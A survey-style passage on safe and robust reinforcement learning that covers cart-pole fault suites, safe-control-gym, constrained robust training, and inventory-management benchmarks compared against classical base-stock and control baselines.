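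Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, implemented eight of the nine obstacles in software. They left out the ninth, explaining a policy's decisions to its operators, because it is hard to measure objectively. Their Real-World RL suite extends DeepMind's Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a cart-pole. The experiments use the swing-up version of cart-pole, which has a continuous force instead of the two fixed pushes and a maximum score of 1,000 per episode.

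The suite creates delays by putting a queue between the controller and the simulator, so that a push or a sensor reading arrives some steps late. A stuck sensor repeats its last value for a while, and a dropped one sends a default value. Between episodes, the suite can also change the pole's length, either by drawing it at random each time or by increasing it gradually to a maximum and then resetting it, which imitates a part that wears out and is replaced.

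The suite also includes three fixed combinations of faults. The table shows their settings for cart-pole and the scores of D4PG and DMPO, two of the strongest algorithms at the time.

| | No faults | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of pushes, in steps | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Delay of readings, in steps | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Delay of rewards, in steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps for which each push lasts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
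| Standard deviation of noise on pushes and readings | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a sensor sticks, and for how many steps | none | 1%, 1 | 5%, 5 | 10%, 10 |
| Chance that a sensor drops out, and for how many steps | none | 1%, 1 | 5%, 5 | 10%, 10 |
| Range of pole length (normally 1.0) | fixed | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Irrelevant random readings | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Score of D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
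| Score of DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |

At the easy level, the algorithms performed close to their best when they faced only one fault. When the same faults were combined, D4PG's score fell by 44%. Researchers who tested one fault at a time would have missed this drop.

Part of the loss may come from the two delays adding up. If a reading arrives three steps late and the resulting push acts three steps late, the response comes six steps after the state it responds to, which is the medium setting for either delay alone. How much of the loss this explains can't be determined from the combined score without removing the faults one by one.

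These conditions hurt performance more on cart-pole, which has one motor, than on a simulated four-legged robot with 12. At the easy level, D4PG lost only 21% of its score on the four-legged robot, less than half its loss on cart-pole. Discussing repeated pushes, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that a body's natural stability matters more than its size. A four-legged robot can stand still without falling, but a balanced pole needs constant correction.

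The scores in the table come from controllers that trained with the faults present, so they measure how well an algorithm learns on a faulty machine. Robust training instead addresses the case where a policy trains on one machine and then runs on another. To test this case, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG without faults and then changed the physical parameters of each simulated body, and in many cases the policy failed completely.

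An uncertainty set of transition models covers only some of these faults. A heavier pole changes which state follows a given state and action, and the set describes that kind of change. With a delay, the next state depends on a push from several steps ago, so the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed are no longer enough to predict it. A common remedy is to add recent history to the state. Todd Hester and Peter Stone did this for a robot vehicle with slow brakes, which let the learner work out the delay's effect for itself.

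The three combined settings leave out safety limits, which the suite handles separately. For cart-pole, it can limit the cart's position, its acceleration, and the pole's angular speed near the upright position. A parameter from 0 to 1 controls how strict each limit is. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added the number of satisfied limits to the reward, violations fell quickly as they gave that number more weight, but too much weight made the controllers perform the task poorly.

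### Taking the worst of three simulators

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) used the same suite to study safety limits and model error together in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They first trained a constrained but non-robust version of D4PG on ten tasks until it met its limits on average, then altered the simulated bodies. As the alterations grew, returns fell and violations of the limits rose.

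They define each task by six entries: the body, the version of the task, the safety limit, the setting of the strictness dial, the permitted rate of violations, and the physical parameter that changes. Their worked example changes the length of a swinging pole. Three of the six tasks in the final experiments use cart-pole, and each changes one parameter: the damping of the cart's motion, the damping of the pole's hinge, or the pole's mass. All three limit the pole's angular speed near the upright position. The policy may break that limit on 11.5% of steps, or 115 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

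The method trains against three simulators, one of them the nominal model. The policy acts only in the nominal one. At every step, however, the software also computes where the same push would have led in the others. Let $s'_i$ be the next state in simulator $i$, $V$ the estimated value and $C$ the estimated total constraint-cost. The training target is then

$$r-\lambda c+\gamma\Bigl[\min_i V(s'_i)-\lambda\max_i C(s'_i)\Bigr].$$

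Suppose three simulators produce next states with values of 60, 55 and 50 and constraint-costs of 4, 7 and 5, respectively. The target uses the lowest value, 50, and the highest constraint-cost, 7, although no single simulator produces both. This is the RCMDP of Russel, Benosman and Van Baar with a separate worst case for each total, whereas Bossens picks the one model that is worst for a mixture of the two. The set of simulators is also rectangular, so the worst simulator can change from step to step.

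The training values for the pole's mass were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 kg. The nine test values ran from 0.05 to 0.8 kg, with four inside the training range and five outside it. The two damping tasks had the same split. Mankowitz and colleagues chose all these values by hand.

The results below are averages over the six tasks and all the test values. The excess is the number of percentage points by which the violation rate exceeded the permitted rate.

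| Worst case applied to | D4PG return | D4PG excess | DMPO return | DMPO excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 18 | 599 | 19 |
| Return only | 708 | 17 | 686 | 19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 11 | 674 | 12 |
| Both | 734 | 10 | 752 | 10 |

Protecting the return alone did almost nothing for safety. Protecting the constraint removed roughly two-fifths of the excess violations, and protecting both gave the highest return as well. On penalised return, which combines the two measures, protecting both was again best, followed by protecting the constraint alone and then the return alone. With D4PG, the 61-point gain in return is smaller than the reported spread of each average, about 80 to 90 points. The drop in violations is clearer. Even so, the share of steps on which the best policies broke their limits was still 10 percentage points higher than the tasks allowed.

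Mankowitz and colleagues discuss two cart-pole tasks in detail, with changes in the cart's damping and the pole's mass. On these tasks, the D4PG version that protected both totals had its largest advantage when the changes were largest. On a simulated walking robot, however, the robust policies stayed far below the permitted rate of violations, which suggests they were too cautious.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of assuming the worst case. The cart's damping was nominally 0.001 but ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 in the tests. The robust policies had trained on values of 1.7 and 1.9, while the non-robust ones had trained on nothing similar, so some of the advantage may come from training on more of the test conditions. An extra variant, which averaged the return over the three simulators but kept the worst case for the constraint, reached a return of 723 with an excess of 12 points.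 Averaging thus gave about 50 of the 61 points of return gained with D4PG, although this variant did worse when the changes to the cart-pole were large.

The method also needs a simulator that can compute several futures from the same state. A physical cart gives only one.

### A common test for control theory and reinforcement learning

Control engineers were balancing poles long before reinforcement learning researchers were, but the two fields rarely tested their methods under the same conditions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reviewed work from both and found that papers on learning a robot's dynamics mostly used abstract numerical examples, while papers on safe reinforcement learning mostly used simulations. The largest share of experiments on real robots came from work on certifying learned controllers.

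Even the word "safe" had several meanings. Brunke and colleagues sort methods into three levels of safety. A controller at the highest level satisfies every constraint at every moment. One at the middle level satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability. Methods at the lowest level only encourage safe behaviour, for example by penalising violations or limiting their expected total. The budgets in a constrained MDP belong to this level.

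The same University of Toronto group built *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a shared set of tests with a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, or four-rotor drones. One drone could move only up and down, and the other only within a vertical plane. According to the Dynamic Systems Lab's *Safe Robot Learning* page, OpenAI's Gym had limited appeal for control theorists because it lacked analytical models and a way to specify constraints. *safe-control-gym* added both and kept Gym's programming interface.

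The suite can give a controller the equations of motion as symbolic formulas that software can differentiate. Classical methods need these formulas to plan. The user defines constraints as functions of the state and the push. These functions must stay at or below zero, and the suite reports violations at every step. It can also add noise, sudden jolts or outside forces, and vary the masses and the pole's length. A configuration file stores all these choices so that another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that trials on real robots will eventually be needed, but they chose simulation so that more researchers could take part.

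Their cart-pole comparison had three kinds of controller. The first was the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard solution for a linear system. The second was GP-MPC, which plans several steps ahead with a model and uses data to correct the model's errors. The third was model-free reinforcement learning, using two common algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC).

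All of the controllers balanced the pole. GP-MPC started with a model whose parameters were 150% too high, yet it followed almost the same path as an LQR with the correct parameters. The reinforcement learning algorithms needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the tracking error that GP-MPC had before it learned anything. GP-MPC reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. PPO and SAC eventually balanced the pole about as accurately as GP-MPC.

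Most of this difference in data comes from the model GP-MPC starts with, as Yuan and colleagues say. Even with wrong parameters, that model has the right equations, which for cart-pole fit on two lines. The result fairly measures how much that knowledge helps on cart-pole, but it doesn't show that GP-MPC would keep its advantage on a machine whose equations nobody can write so compactly.

GP-MPC and a learned safety filter again needed much less data to reduce constraint violations than PPO with a safety layer, an extra network that corrects unsafe actions. After enough training, all three had similarly few violations. Plain PPO also improved, but it never had as few violations as GP-MPC or the learned filter.

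No method did best in every robustness test. When the pole's length changed, the two model-based controllers, LQR and GP-MPC, lost less performance than PPO, though PPO did better if it had trained with random lengths. When noise disturbed the pushes, the model-based controllers had no advantage. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its pushes performed well with noise, but less well with a different pole. Robustness to one fault was poor evidence of robustness to another, so it is useful for a suite to produce many kinds of fault.

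These comparisons date from 2021, and the suite has changed since then. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project was still open in May 2025, and its developers had changed the code on the first of that month. The index's *safe-control-gym* page lists five releases, 20 contributors and seven open issues. The suite now also has a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, and researchers were still publishing results from it in 2026.

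### A fault in the suite itself

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different kind of fault in safe-control-gym. Users can set where episodes begin, but for the quadrotors the suite ignored those settings without warning and used its own defaults. With those defaults, about a third of the episodes on the two-dimensional quadrotor, and two-thirds on the three-dimensional one, began outside the limit on the drone's angle. The default figure-eight path for the three-dimensional quadrotor was also impossible to follow safely, because it exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps.

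Such faults distort the measure of safety. A policy that starts outside a limit has broken it before acting, and one that follows its path exactly must break the speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron had themselves published a 96.8% reduction in violations on quadrotor tracking under these conditions. After an audit, they withdrew the figure, repaired the set-up and repeated every experiment. Anyone can catch the first fault by comparing each episode's opening state with the declared limits, but few people would think to check a setting they had just chosen.

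Kushwaha and Biron report the ignored settings only for the quadrotors, which gives no reason to doubt cart-pole's starting positions. They did have to correct a cart-pole result, because they had claimed no violations in an earlier study and the audit showed that one of its two methods broke a limit on about 14% of steps. They then changed how the policies learn.

The corrected method places a safety filter between the policy and the cart. Let $h(x)$ measure how far the state $x$ is inside a limit. The filter requires

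$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t),$$

with $\eta=0.5$ on these tasks. If the cart is 0.4 m from its limit, it must still be at least 0.2 m away after the next step. When the policy proposes a push that would break this rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest push that satisfies it. To predict the next state, the filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the state by a longer list of features whose changes are roughly linear. An added margin allows for the model's errors.

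The table compares SAC with and without the filter on the two cart-pole tasks, balancing and following a moving target. An episode is unsafe if it violates at least one limit that the filter protects.

| Method | Return, balancing | Return, following | Unsafe episodes, balancing | Unsafe episodes, following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 137 | 141 | 32.4% | 58.0% |
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 118 | 136 | 6.0% | 1.2% |
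| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 136 | 137 | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| SAC with the filter | 136 | 136 | 0% | 0% |

The policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier stayed well below the limit of violations on 1% of steps, averaging 0.1% on one task and 0.3% on the other. Nearly one in ten episodes on the second task was still unsafe, since a limit on the average violation rate guarantees little about individual episodes.

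A heavy enough fixed penalty matched the filter on cart-pole. With ten times the weight, no episode was unsafe and the return was 135 on both tasks. The same increase reduced the quadrotors' return by between 44% and 61%, so a weight tuned on cart-pole would have been a poor choice for them. The filter avoids this tuning, but somebody has to specify its limits and margins for each task.

Cart-pole also exposed a weakness in training through a filter. In 4 of the first 10 runs, the policy never learned, and its return stayed between 8 and 32. In one of these runs, the filter turned 55% of all possible pushes into the same push. Those pushes then had identical results, so training provided no signal for choosing among them. Adding a small penalty for each correction by the filter restored a training signal, and all 4 runs recovered.

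Because episodes take little computation, Kushwaha and Biron could test each finished policy on 300 new ones. A policy passed if at most 8 were unsafe, which supports, with 95% confidence, a risk below 5% per episode. They began with a margin eight times the normal size, and every cart-pole policy failed because the enlarged limits could not all be met at once. All of them passed with smaller margins, and most needed no margin. The policies trained with SAC did depend on the filter. With it switched off, they were unsafe in 29.5% of balancing episodes and 15.3% of following episodes.

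But when each push arrived one step late, 93% and 100% of episodes on the two cart-pole tasks became unsafe, even when the filter used the simulator's own physical equations instead of the learned model. The results with the learned model were nearly the same, so better predictions of the undelayed cart would not have helped. The three SAC versions without the filter did little better, with 77% to 100% of episodes unsafe.

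In the Real-World RL suite, by contrast, a delay of three steps did little harm on its own. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained their controllers with the delay present and used a score that a brief lapse lowers only slightly. Kushwaha and Biron introduced the delay only after training and counted an episode as unsafe after a single violation. Steps can also differ in length between simulators, so delays would be easier to compare if researchers reported them in seconds.

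## The case for harder problems and strong conventional baselines

Kushwaha and Biron, like many researchers in this field, mainly compared learned policies with one another. Operations researchers and control engineers want comparisons with conventional methods, because a learned policy is of little practical interest unless it does better than the ordering rules shops already have and the controllers that already balance poles. safe-control-gym includes a standard controller for its cart-pole, but the inventory experiments on robust constrained policies have had no conventional baseline. Russel and colleagues compared three versions of their own training method when they introduced the RCMDP, and Bossens later compared six learning algorithms.

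### Ordering rules that need no training

A base-stock policy has one parameter, the level $y$ to which the seller restocks each period. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) restates the classical result that this policy is optimal when orders arrive immediately, unmet demand is lost, demand follows the same distribution every period and orders carry no fixed charge.

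With the prices used earlier and demand with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the best level is about 13. It comes from asking whether one more item is worth stocking. If demand exceeds $y$, an extra item earns the margin of 1.50. If not, the seller pays 0.03 to hold it and buys one item fewer next period, but that saving comes a period late and is worth only $0.99\times2.49\approx2.465$ today. An unsold item therefore costs $0.03+2.49-2.465=0.055$, and raising the level pays until

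$$1.50\,\Pr(D>y)=0.055\,\Pr(D\le y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(D\le y)=\frac{1.50}{1.50+0.055}\approx0.965.$$

A normal distribution reaches this probability, called the critical ratio, 1.81 standard deviations above the mean, which gives $y=8+1.81\times3\approx13.4$. The seller only needs to look one period ahead because leftover stock never exceeds $y$, so the seller can always return to the best level.

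The best level depends heavily on what happens to unsold items. If they spoiled overnight, their whole purchase price would be lost, so the ratio would fall to $1.50/4.02\approx0.37$ and the level to about 7. The same applies in the last period of a 100-period episode, when leftovers have no further use, but keeping the level at 13.4 to the end reduces the episode's profit by less than 1%.

The right base-stock level also depends on when orders arrive. Bossens gives the prices and the demand distribution but doesn't state whether an order arrives before or after that period's customers. If it arrives after them, the stock has to cover two periods of demand, with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4.2. If customers are willing to wait, the same ratio then gives a level of about 24, counting items on order. The tutorial for Stockpyl, an inventory simulation library, warns that its simulated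 seller sees demand before ordering, so a textbook problem with immediate delivery has to be entered with a delivery time of one period. An experimenter who used 13.4 in an environment with late deliveries would weaken the base-stock rule and make a learned policy look better than it is.

Many suppliers also charge a fixed fee per order, which makes small daily orders wasteful. The standard remedy is an $(s,S)$ policy, where $s$ and $S$ are stock levels, not MDP states. When stock falls to $s$ or below, the seller orders enough to bring it up to $S$. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that such a policy is optimal with a fixed fee when unmet demand waits for the next delivery. With a fee of 5 per order and the prices above, the usual formula for batch size gives about 38 items, nearly five periods of demand.

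Both rules can stop being optimal when deliveries take time and customers don't wait. Maggiar and colleagues describe that problem as notoriously difficult even with steady demand. They cite research in which only about 17% of shoppers would postpone a purchase when an item was out of stock. Theorists often assume that customers wait, because that makes the mathematics easier.

### A simple rule for the constrained problem

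The plain base-stock rule exceeds Bossens's purchasing limit too often to stay within the budget. The obvious fix is to order enough to bring stock up to 13, but never more than the limit, which is 11 items when stock is 2 or less and 8 otherwise. Stock after ordering is then always between 11 and 13. By a rough calculation, this cap raises lost sales from 0.06 to about 0.11 per period and reduces profit by less than 1%.

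This capped rule has zero constraint-cost under every demand distribution, because the constraint-cost depends only on the stock and the order, both of which the seller knows, so no uncertainty set can make it exceed the budget. Bossens also keeps the purchasing limit fixed when changing demand in the tests, so the rule would incur no penalty there either. The cap would reduce profit more in that version, because demand varies more, with a standard deviation of two-thirds of the mean.

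Five of Bossens's six learning algorithms had an average penalised return below −3,000 in those tests. The best averaged 31.8, equal to the margin on about 21 sales over 100 periods. That average may combine profitable runs with a few heavily penalised ones, or the policies may sell very little. Testing the capped rule the same way would show how much of the difficulty came from the problem and how much from the training.

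### Balancing a pole with four numbers

Because cart-pole is almost linear near the upright position, its equations of motion become much simpler there. With the standard constants, and without the small term in $\dot\theta^2$, they are

$$\ddot\theta\approx15.8\,\theta-1.46\,F,\qquad \ddot x\approx0.98\,F-0.72\,\theta.$$

A force that is a weighted sum of the four state variables can make every small disturbance die away. One choice, with the angle in radians, is

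$$F=1.1\,x+2.8\,\dot x+34\,\theta+8.7\,\dot\theta.$$

When the pole is at rest 3 degrees to the right, the controller pushes right with 1.8 newtons, which moves the cart back under the pole. Because the weight on $x$ is positive, the controller pushes a cart that is too far right even further right. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to catch it. With these weights, the controller corrects the pole's angle over roughly a quarter of a second and the cart's position over roughly a second. Even at the failure angle of 12 degrees, a pole at rest needs only 7.1 newtons, and the cart's motor can supply 10. In the standard task, which allows only full pushes, the controller can push right when the sum is positive and left when it is negative.

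The rule also tolerates errors in the model. In the linear equations with a time step of 0.02 seconds, the same four weights keep the pole stable at any length from 0.2 to 2.5 times normal. A robust training method tested by changing the pole's length should therefore be compared with this rule, which needs no training or uncertainty set. If the only baseline is a non-robust neural network, the method may outperform it by fixing a weakness that a simpler controller never had.

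The swing-up task is harder because the linear approximation fails. When the pole hangs below the horizontal, $\cos\theta$ is negative, so a push turns the pole in the opposite direction than it would above the horizontal. Engineers usually pump energy into the swing first and switch to a linear controller near the top, so this task also has a conventional baseline for a learned policy.

### A common test for ordering methods

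*gym-invmgmt*, which Reza Barati and Qinmin Vivian Hu published in May 2026, compares conventional and learned ordering methods on the same tests. Its default network has nine locations. Raw-material suppliers feed three factories with limited capacity, the factories ship through two distributors, and one retailer sells to customers. A controller chooses the orders on 11 supply links in each of 30 periods. An order may take several periods to arrive, and a distributor can send only what it has in stock. The second network is a simple chain of five locations.

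Barati and Hu combine the two networks with four kinds of demand: steady demand, a trend with seasons, the same pattern with a sudden shock, and a replay of a volatile month of sales of one item at a Walmart store. Unmet demand is either backordered or lost. In some scenarios, shortages also reduce later demand. Each period with a shortage multiplies mean demand by 0.90, and each period without one multiplies it by only 1.01, within fixed limits. Making up for one shortage takes between 10 and 11 periods without one, so demand tends to shrink unless at least 91.4% of periods are free of shortages. Of the 32 possible scenarios, Barati and Hu keep 22, leaving out combinations that made little sense.

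A blind method has to estimate demand from past sales. An informed method is given the scenario's demand parameters but not individual future sales. The benchmark also includes an oracle that is given those sales, and Barati and Hu report every other method's profit as a percentage of the oracle's. They tested 29 configurations, plus one that uses a language model, on ten random seeds per scenario. The table gives a selection.

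| Method | Access | Steady demand | Changing demand | Customers remember shortages | All 22 scenarios | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | informed | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 | 7.7 |
| Stochastic programming | blind | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 | 10.3 |
| Planning for average demand | informed | 80 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 1.0 |
| Base-stock rule adapted to networks | informed | 88 | 67 | 71 | 72 | 0.05 |
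| $(s,S)$ rule | blind | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 | 0.03 |
| PPO with a transformer network | informed | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 | 0.23 |
| PPO correcting a base-stock rule | informed | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 0.22 |
| SAC | informed | −13 | 35 | 73 | 40 | 0.14 |
| Imitation of an expert (DAgger) | blind | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 | 0.27 |

Stochastic programming simulates a branching tree of possible future demands and finds the orders that do best on average over the branches. It places only the first period's orders, then repeats the calculation from the new state. Planning for average demand works the same way but considers only one future, in which demand always equals its forecast. It therefore holds no extra stock in case of a busy week, which explains most of the gap between 95% and 58%. Correct demand parameters improved stochastic programming by 29 percentage points but planning for the average by only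 9, because the latter can't use information about variability.

The best learned policy reached 75%, only about three points more than the informed base-stock rule. The scores of both varied by 12 to 14 points across scenarios. With steady demand, the base-stock rule led 88% to 74%. Among blind methods, the $(s,S)$ rule did slightly better than both SAC and the policy that corrects a base-stock rule. The learned policies' main advantage was that they ran faster than stochastic programming. The transformer policy took about a thirtieth as long as informed stochastic programming, which matters to a company ordering many thousands of products, though a single warehouse could easily wait eight seconds for a month's orders.

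The learned policies also failed in ways that the rules didn't. The imitation policy almost matched the oracle under steady demand but fell to 33% when demand changed, because the change produced situations its expert had never demonstrated. Informed SAC lost money on average under steady demand and did 20 points worse overall than blind SAC. Barati and Hu trained many policies only once for each network, so the SAC result may reflect an unlucky run rather than a general weakness. In a separate test on four unfamiliar networks, a learned policy earned 41% to 84% of a simple rule's profit but did not reliably send goods to new shops.

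A small language model reached 60% when it set a few parameters once per episode and left the orders to ordinary code. When the same model chose order quantities directly, it over-ordered and often gave answers in an unusable format.

### How the rules of a test change the ranking

Barati and Hu argue that a method's rank depends on the rules of the evaluation as much as on the method. In their results, imitation beat blind stochastic programming by three points under steady demand but lost to it by 28 under changing demand. SAC had the lowest steady-demand score in the table but tied for the highest among learned policies when customers remembered shortages.

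A study's conclusion can depend on the information each method receives. An informed transformer policy beats blind stochastic programming, 75% to 66%, but stochastic programming wins by 20 points when both methods have the same information. Both comparisons use the same network and customers, so readers couldn't tell them apart unless the paper reported what information each method had.

Some of the benchmark's remaining choices favour the conventional methods. Each learned policy had to handle every kind of demand on its network without retraining, while stochastic programming solved each situation from scratch. The informed version was also given the future changes in average demand, which few companies know. Barati and Hu present the 22 scenarios as a controlled comparison rather than a representative sample of supply chains. The oracle is only an approximate reference when customers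 remember shortages, because future demand then depends on earlier orders.

### Learned policies against inventory heuristics

Earlier comparisons are similarly mixed. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2018, final version 2022), Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues tuned A3C, a standard deep learning algorithm, on three problems that have no practical exact solution: one with lost sales and delivery delays, one with a choice between two suppliers, and one with several levels of warehouses. Maggiar and colleagues summarise that A3C performed about as well as common heuristics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion from the benchmark evidence of that period. It finds that learning could match strong heuristics on some problems after resource-intensive tuning, but that specialised rules often beat it.

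Larger gains appear where the conventional rule no longer fits the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Solving Management Problems* (2024) lists several such results for networks of warehouses and shops. In one, A3C beat base-stock rules with constant levels. In the "beer game", a classroom exercise in which four firms in a chain order from each other, a learned policy beat base-stock when the other three firms ordered as real people do. Harsha, in *Math Programming Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Echelon Inventory Management*, reports an average gain of 51.3% over a base-stock heuristic in complex supply chains. The gain over other learning methods was at most 9.6% on average, so most of the 51.3% came from problems on which base-stock was easy to beat.

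Maggiar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, started from a problem with a known answer. They trained one policy on 40,000 simulated products with different prices and demand, using a single sales history per product. Its inputs included the last 32 periods of demand, but neither the demand distribution nor the form of the best rule. On 100,000 new products it earned an average of 4,549 per period, compared with 4,568 for a base-stock rule that used each product's true distribution. A base-stock rule that estimated the distribution from the same 32 periods also averaged 4,549. For the products they inspected, the policy had in effect learned a base-stock rule, ordering one fewer item for each extra item in stock.

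This result confirms that the training works, but the formula already solves that problem without a neural network. The practical case depends on the paper's other problems, which include late deliveries, perishable goods, two suppliers or the option to return stock. On these, the same method matched or beat established heuristics. The method also relies on knowing the stock equation. Since customers' demand doesn't depend on what the seller orders, the method can replay past demand under any policy and calculate directly how a small change to the policy would have changed profit. General-purpose algorithms such as PPO don't use this knowledge.

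Conventional knowledge can also be built into the policy. In *DeepStock* (2026), the network chooses a target level, and the order is that target minus the stock already on its way, or zero if the difference is negative. According to the survey, this reduced the number of hyperparameter settings needed to beat a strong competing method from 32 to 7 for PPO and from 17 to 11 for deep deterministic policy gradient. The survey also reports that Alibaba has deployed the method. The gym-invmgmt policy that corrects a base-stock rule has a similar design, and under steady demand it ranked second among the table's learned policies, behind the imitation policy.

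### Many products in one warehouse

Operations researchers also object that real sellers rarely manage one product at a time. Conventional methods can still handle a shared warehouse if nothing else complicates the problem. Suppose a seller has two products with the prices above and a mean demand of 8 each, but with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Separately, their best levels are 13.4 and 9.8, which total 23.2. If the warehouse holds only 20 items, the seller should lower both levels until they fit and an extra space would add the same profit whichever product used it. The levels are then 11 and 9, and each product has a 16% chance of running short. One more space would add about 0.19 to profit per period. This number is a price on space and plays the same role as a Lagrange multiplier.

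The calculation is exact only if deliveries are immediate. When they take time, the seller orders before knowing how much room there will be. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Resources for Inventory Management* (2022) studies such a store, where goods ordered earlier can arrive together and overflow the shelves. It treats each product as a separate learner, because a single policy for all of them would involve choosing from an enormous number of possible orders.

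Several benchmarks have added these complications step by step. *OR-Gym* (2020) introduced a standard set of operations research problems with the same programming interface as OpenAI Gym, and argued that many existing tasks had no direct industrial use. Its inventory problem, which gym-invmgmt builds on, has one product moving through several stages with limited production and storage. *MARLIM* (2023) has 50 products, with demand fitted to real data, random delivery times and limited storage. It compares its learned policies with a conventional rule based on minimum and maximum stock.

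*A Versatile Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Inventory Management* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents MABIM, which covers more than 2,000 products in several levels of warehouses. Each product at each level has its own learner. *Knowing What Not to Do* (2024) describes the reward as combining the profit on sales with the costs of ordering, storage, late deliveries to customers and overflow. The tasks test five difficulties separately: scale, cooperation, competition, generalization and robustness. The methods tested include base-stock and $(s,S)$ rules, so researchers can check whether a learned policy that can handle 2,000 products also earns more than a rule applied to each product.

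The capacity limit may itself be uncertain. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) studies products at Amazon that share storage space and the labour needed to unload deliveries. Amazon has only one historical record of how these limits changed, so the paper generates many other plausible records and tests policies on those too. In an RCMDP, by contrast, the budget is fixed and known in advance. Bossens's purchasing limit stays the same even when demand changes, so it leaves out the uncertainty about capacity that a large retailer has to plan for.

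### What a test of convergence needs

Theorists can reply that they often use inventory problems to compare methods rather than to manage real stock. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), for example, uses one to compare how two algorithms converge to the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. The relevant competitor is another algorithm for the same mathematical problem. A base-stock rule with its level set for the nominal demand doesn't attempt to solve that problem, so beating it wouldn't be evidence about convergence. The same applies when Bossens and Nitanda report that mirror descent reaches good solutions faster than competing algorithms on constrained inventory tasks, or when Russel and colleagues use the familiar prices to compare shapes of uncertainty set.

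The reply is sound for claims about algorithms, but it doesn't cover claims that a method is ready for use, which papers in this field often begin with. Russel and colleagues motivated the RCMDP by the needs of real applications and said they validated the concept on inventory management, but their evidence was a plot of returns from three versions of one algorithm.

A conventional rule can also help when the only question is whether training converged. In the RCMDP experiment, the robust policy trained with a constraint had a higher expected return than the one trained without it. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable value of the objective, so either the plotted return was not the quantity that training maximized, or the unconstrained run stopped short of its optimum. The critical ratio gives the highest expected return for the true demand distribution, and plotting that return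 would have shown how far below it each policy finished.

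## Estimating uncertainty sets from data

A base-stock level of 13 is right only if the seller knows how demand varies, but a real seller has to estimate this from past sales. Robust training is meant to protect against errors in the estimate, so its value depends on how well the uncertainty set describes those errors. The guarantee may fail if the set is too small, while a set that is too large means the policy is trained for disasters that the data rule out. In inventory experiments, researchers usually build the set from a log of observed transitions, using a formula that doesn't use any knowledge of how a shop works.

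### The Hoeffding radius

For each state and action, the log lists the states that followed. If a pair appears $n$ times, its nominal model is the share of those $n$ transitions that went to each next state. The uncertainty set is the $L_1$ ball around that estimate, with radius

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

$S$ and $A$ now stand for the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the experimenter accepts.

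The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The $L_1$ distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. For one group, the chance that the observed share misses the true probability by $\alpha/2$ or more in a given direction is at most $e^{-n\alpha^2/2}$. There are $2^S$ groups and $SA$ state-action pairs, so the chance of such an error for at least one group and pair is at most $SA\,2^S e^{-n\alpha^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the radius.

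With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model then lies inside all the balls. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove that in this case the robust value of every policy is no higher than its true value. The seller can therefore rely on the policy to earn at least its robust value on average, unless the data were unusually misleading.

The price of that promise is a very large set.

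| Stock levels | Order sizes | Samples per pair | $\delta$ | Radius | Probability the adversary can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 32% |
| 20 | 20 | 4,400 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 64% |
| 100 | 100 | 16,200 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 5% |

With 100 samples per state-action pair, the adversary can move a third of the probability at every step in a small store with 20 stock levels. In the larger store, with 100 stock levels, the radius is 1.27, and the greatest possible distance between two distributions is 2. The radii are this large mainly because of the term $2^S$, which contributes 13.9 of the 22.2 in the logarithm for the small store and 69.3 of the 80.8 for the larger one.

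More data shrinks the radius slowly, because $n$ is under a square root. In the small store, a radius of 0.1 takes about 4,400 samples for each of 400 pairs. The total is nearly 1.8 million samples, or about 4,900 years of data at one transition a day.

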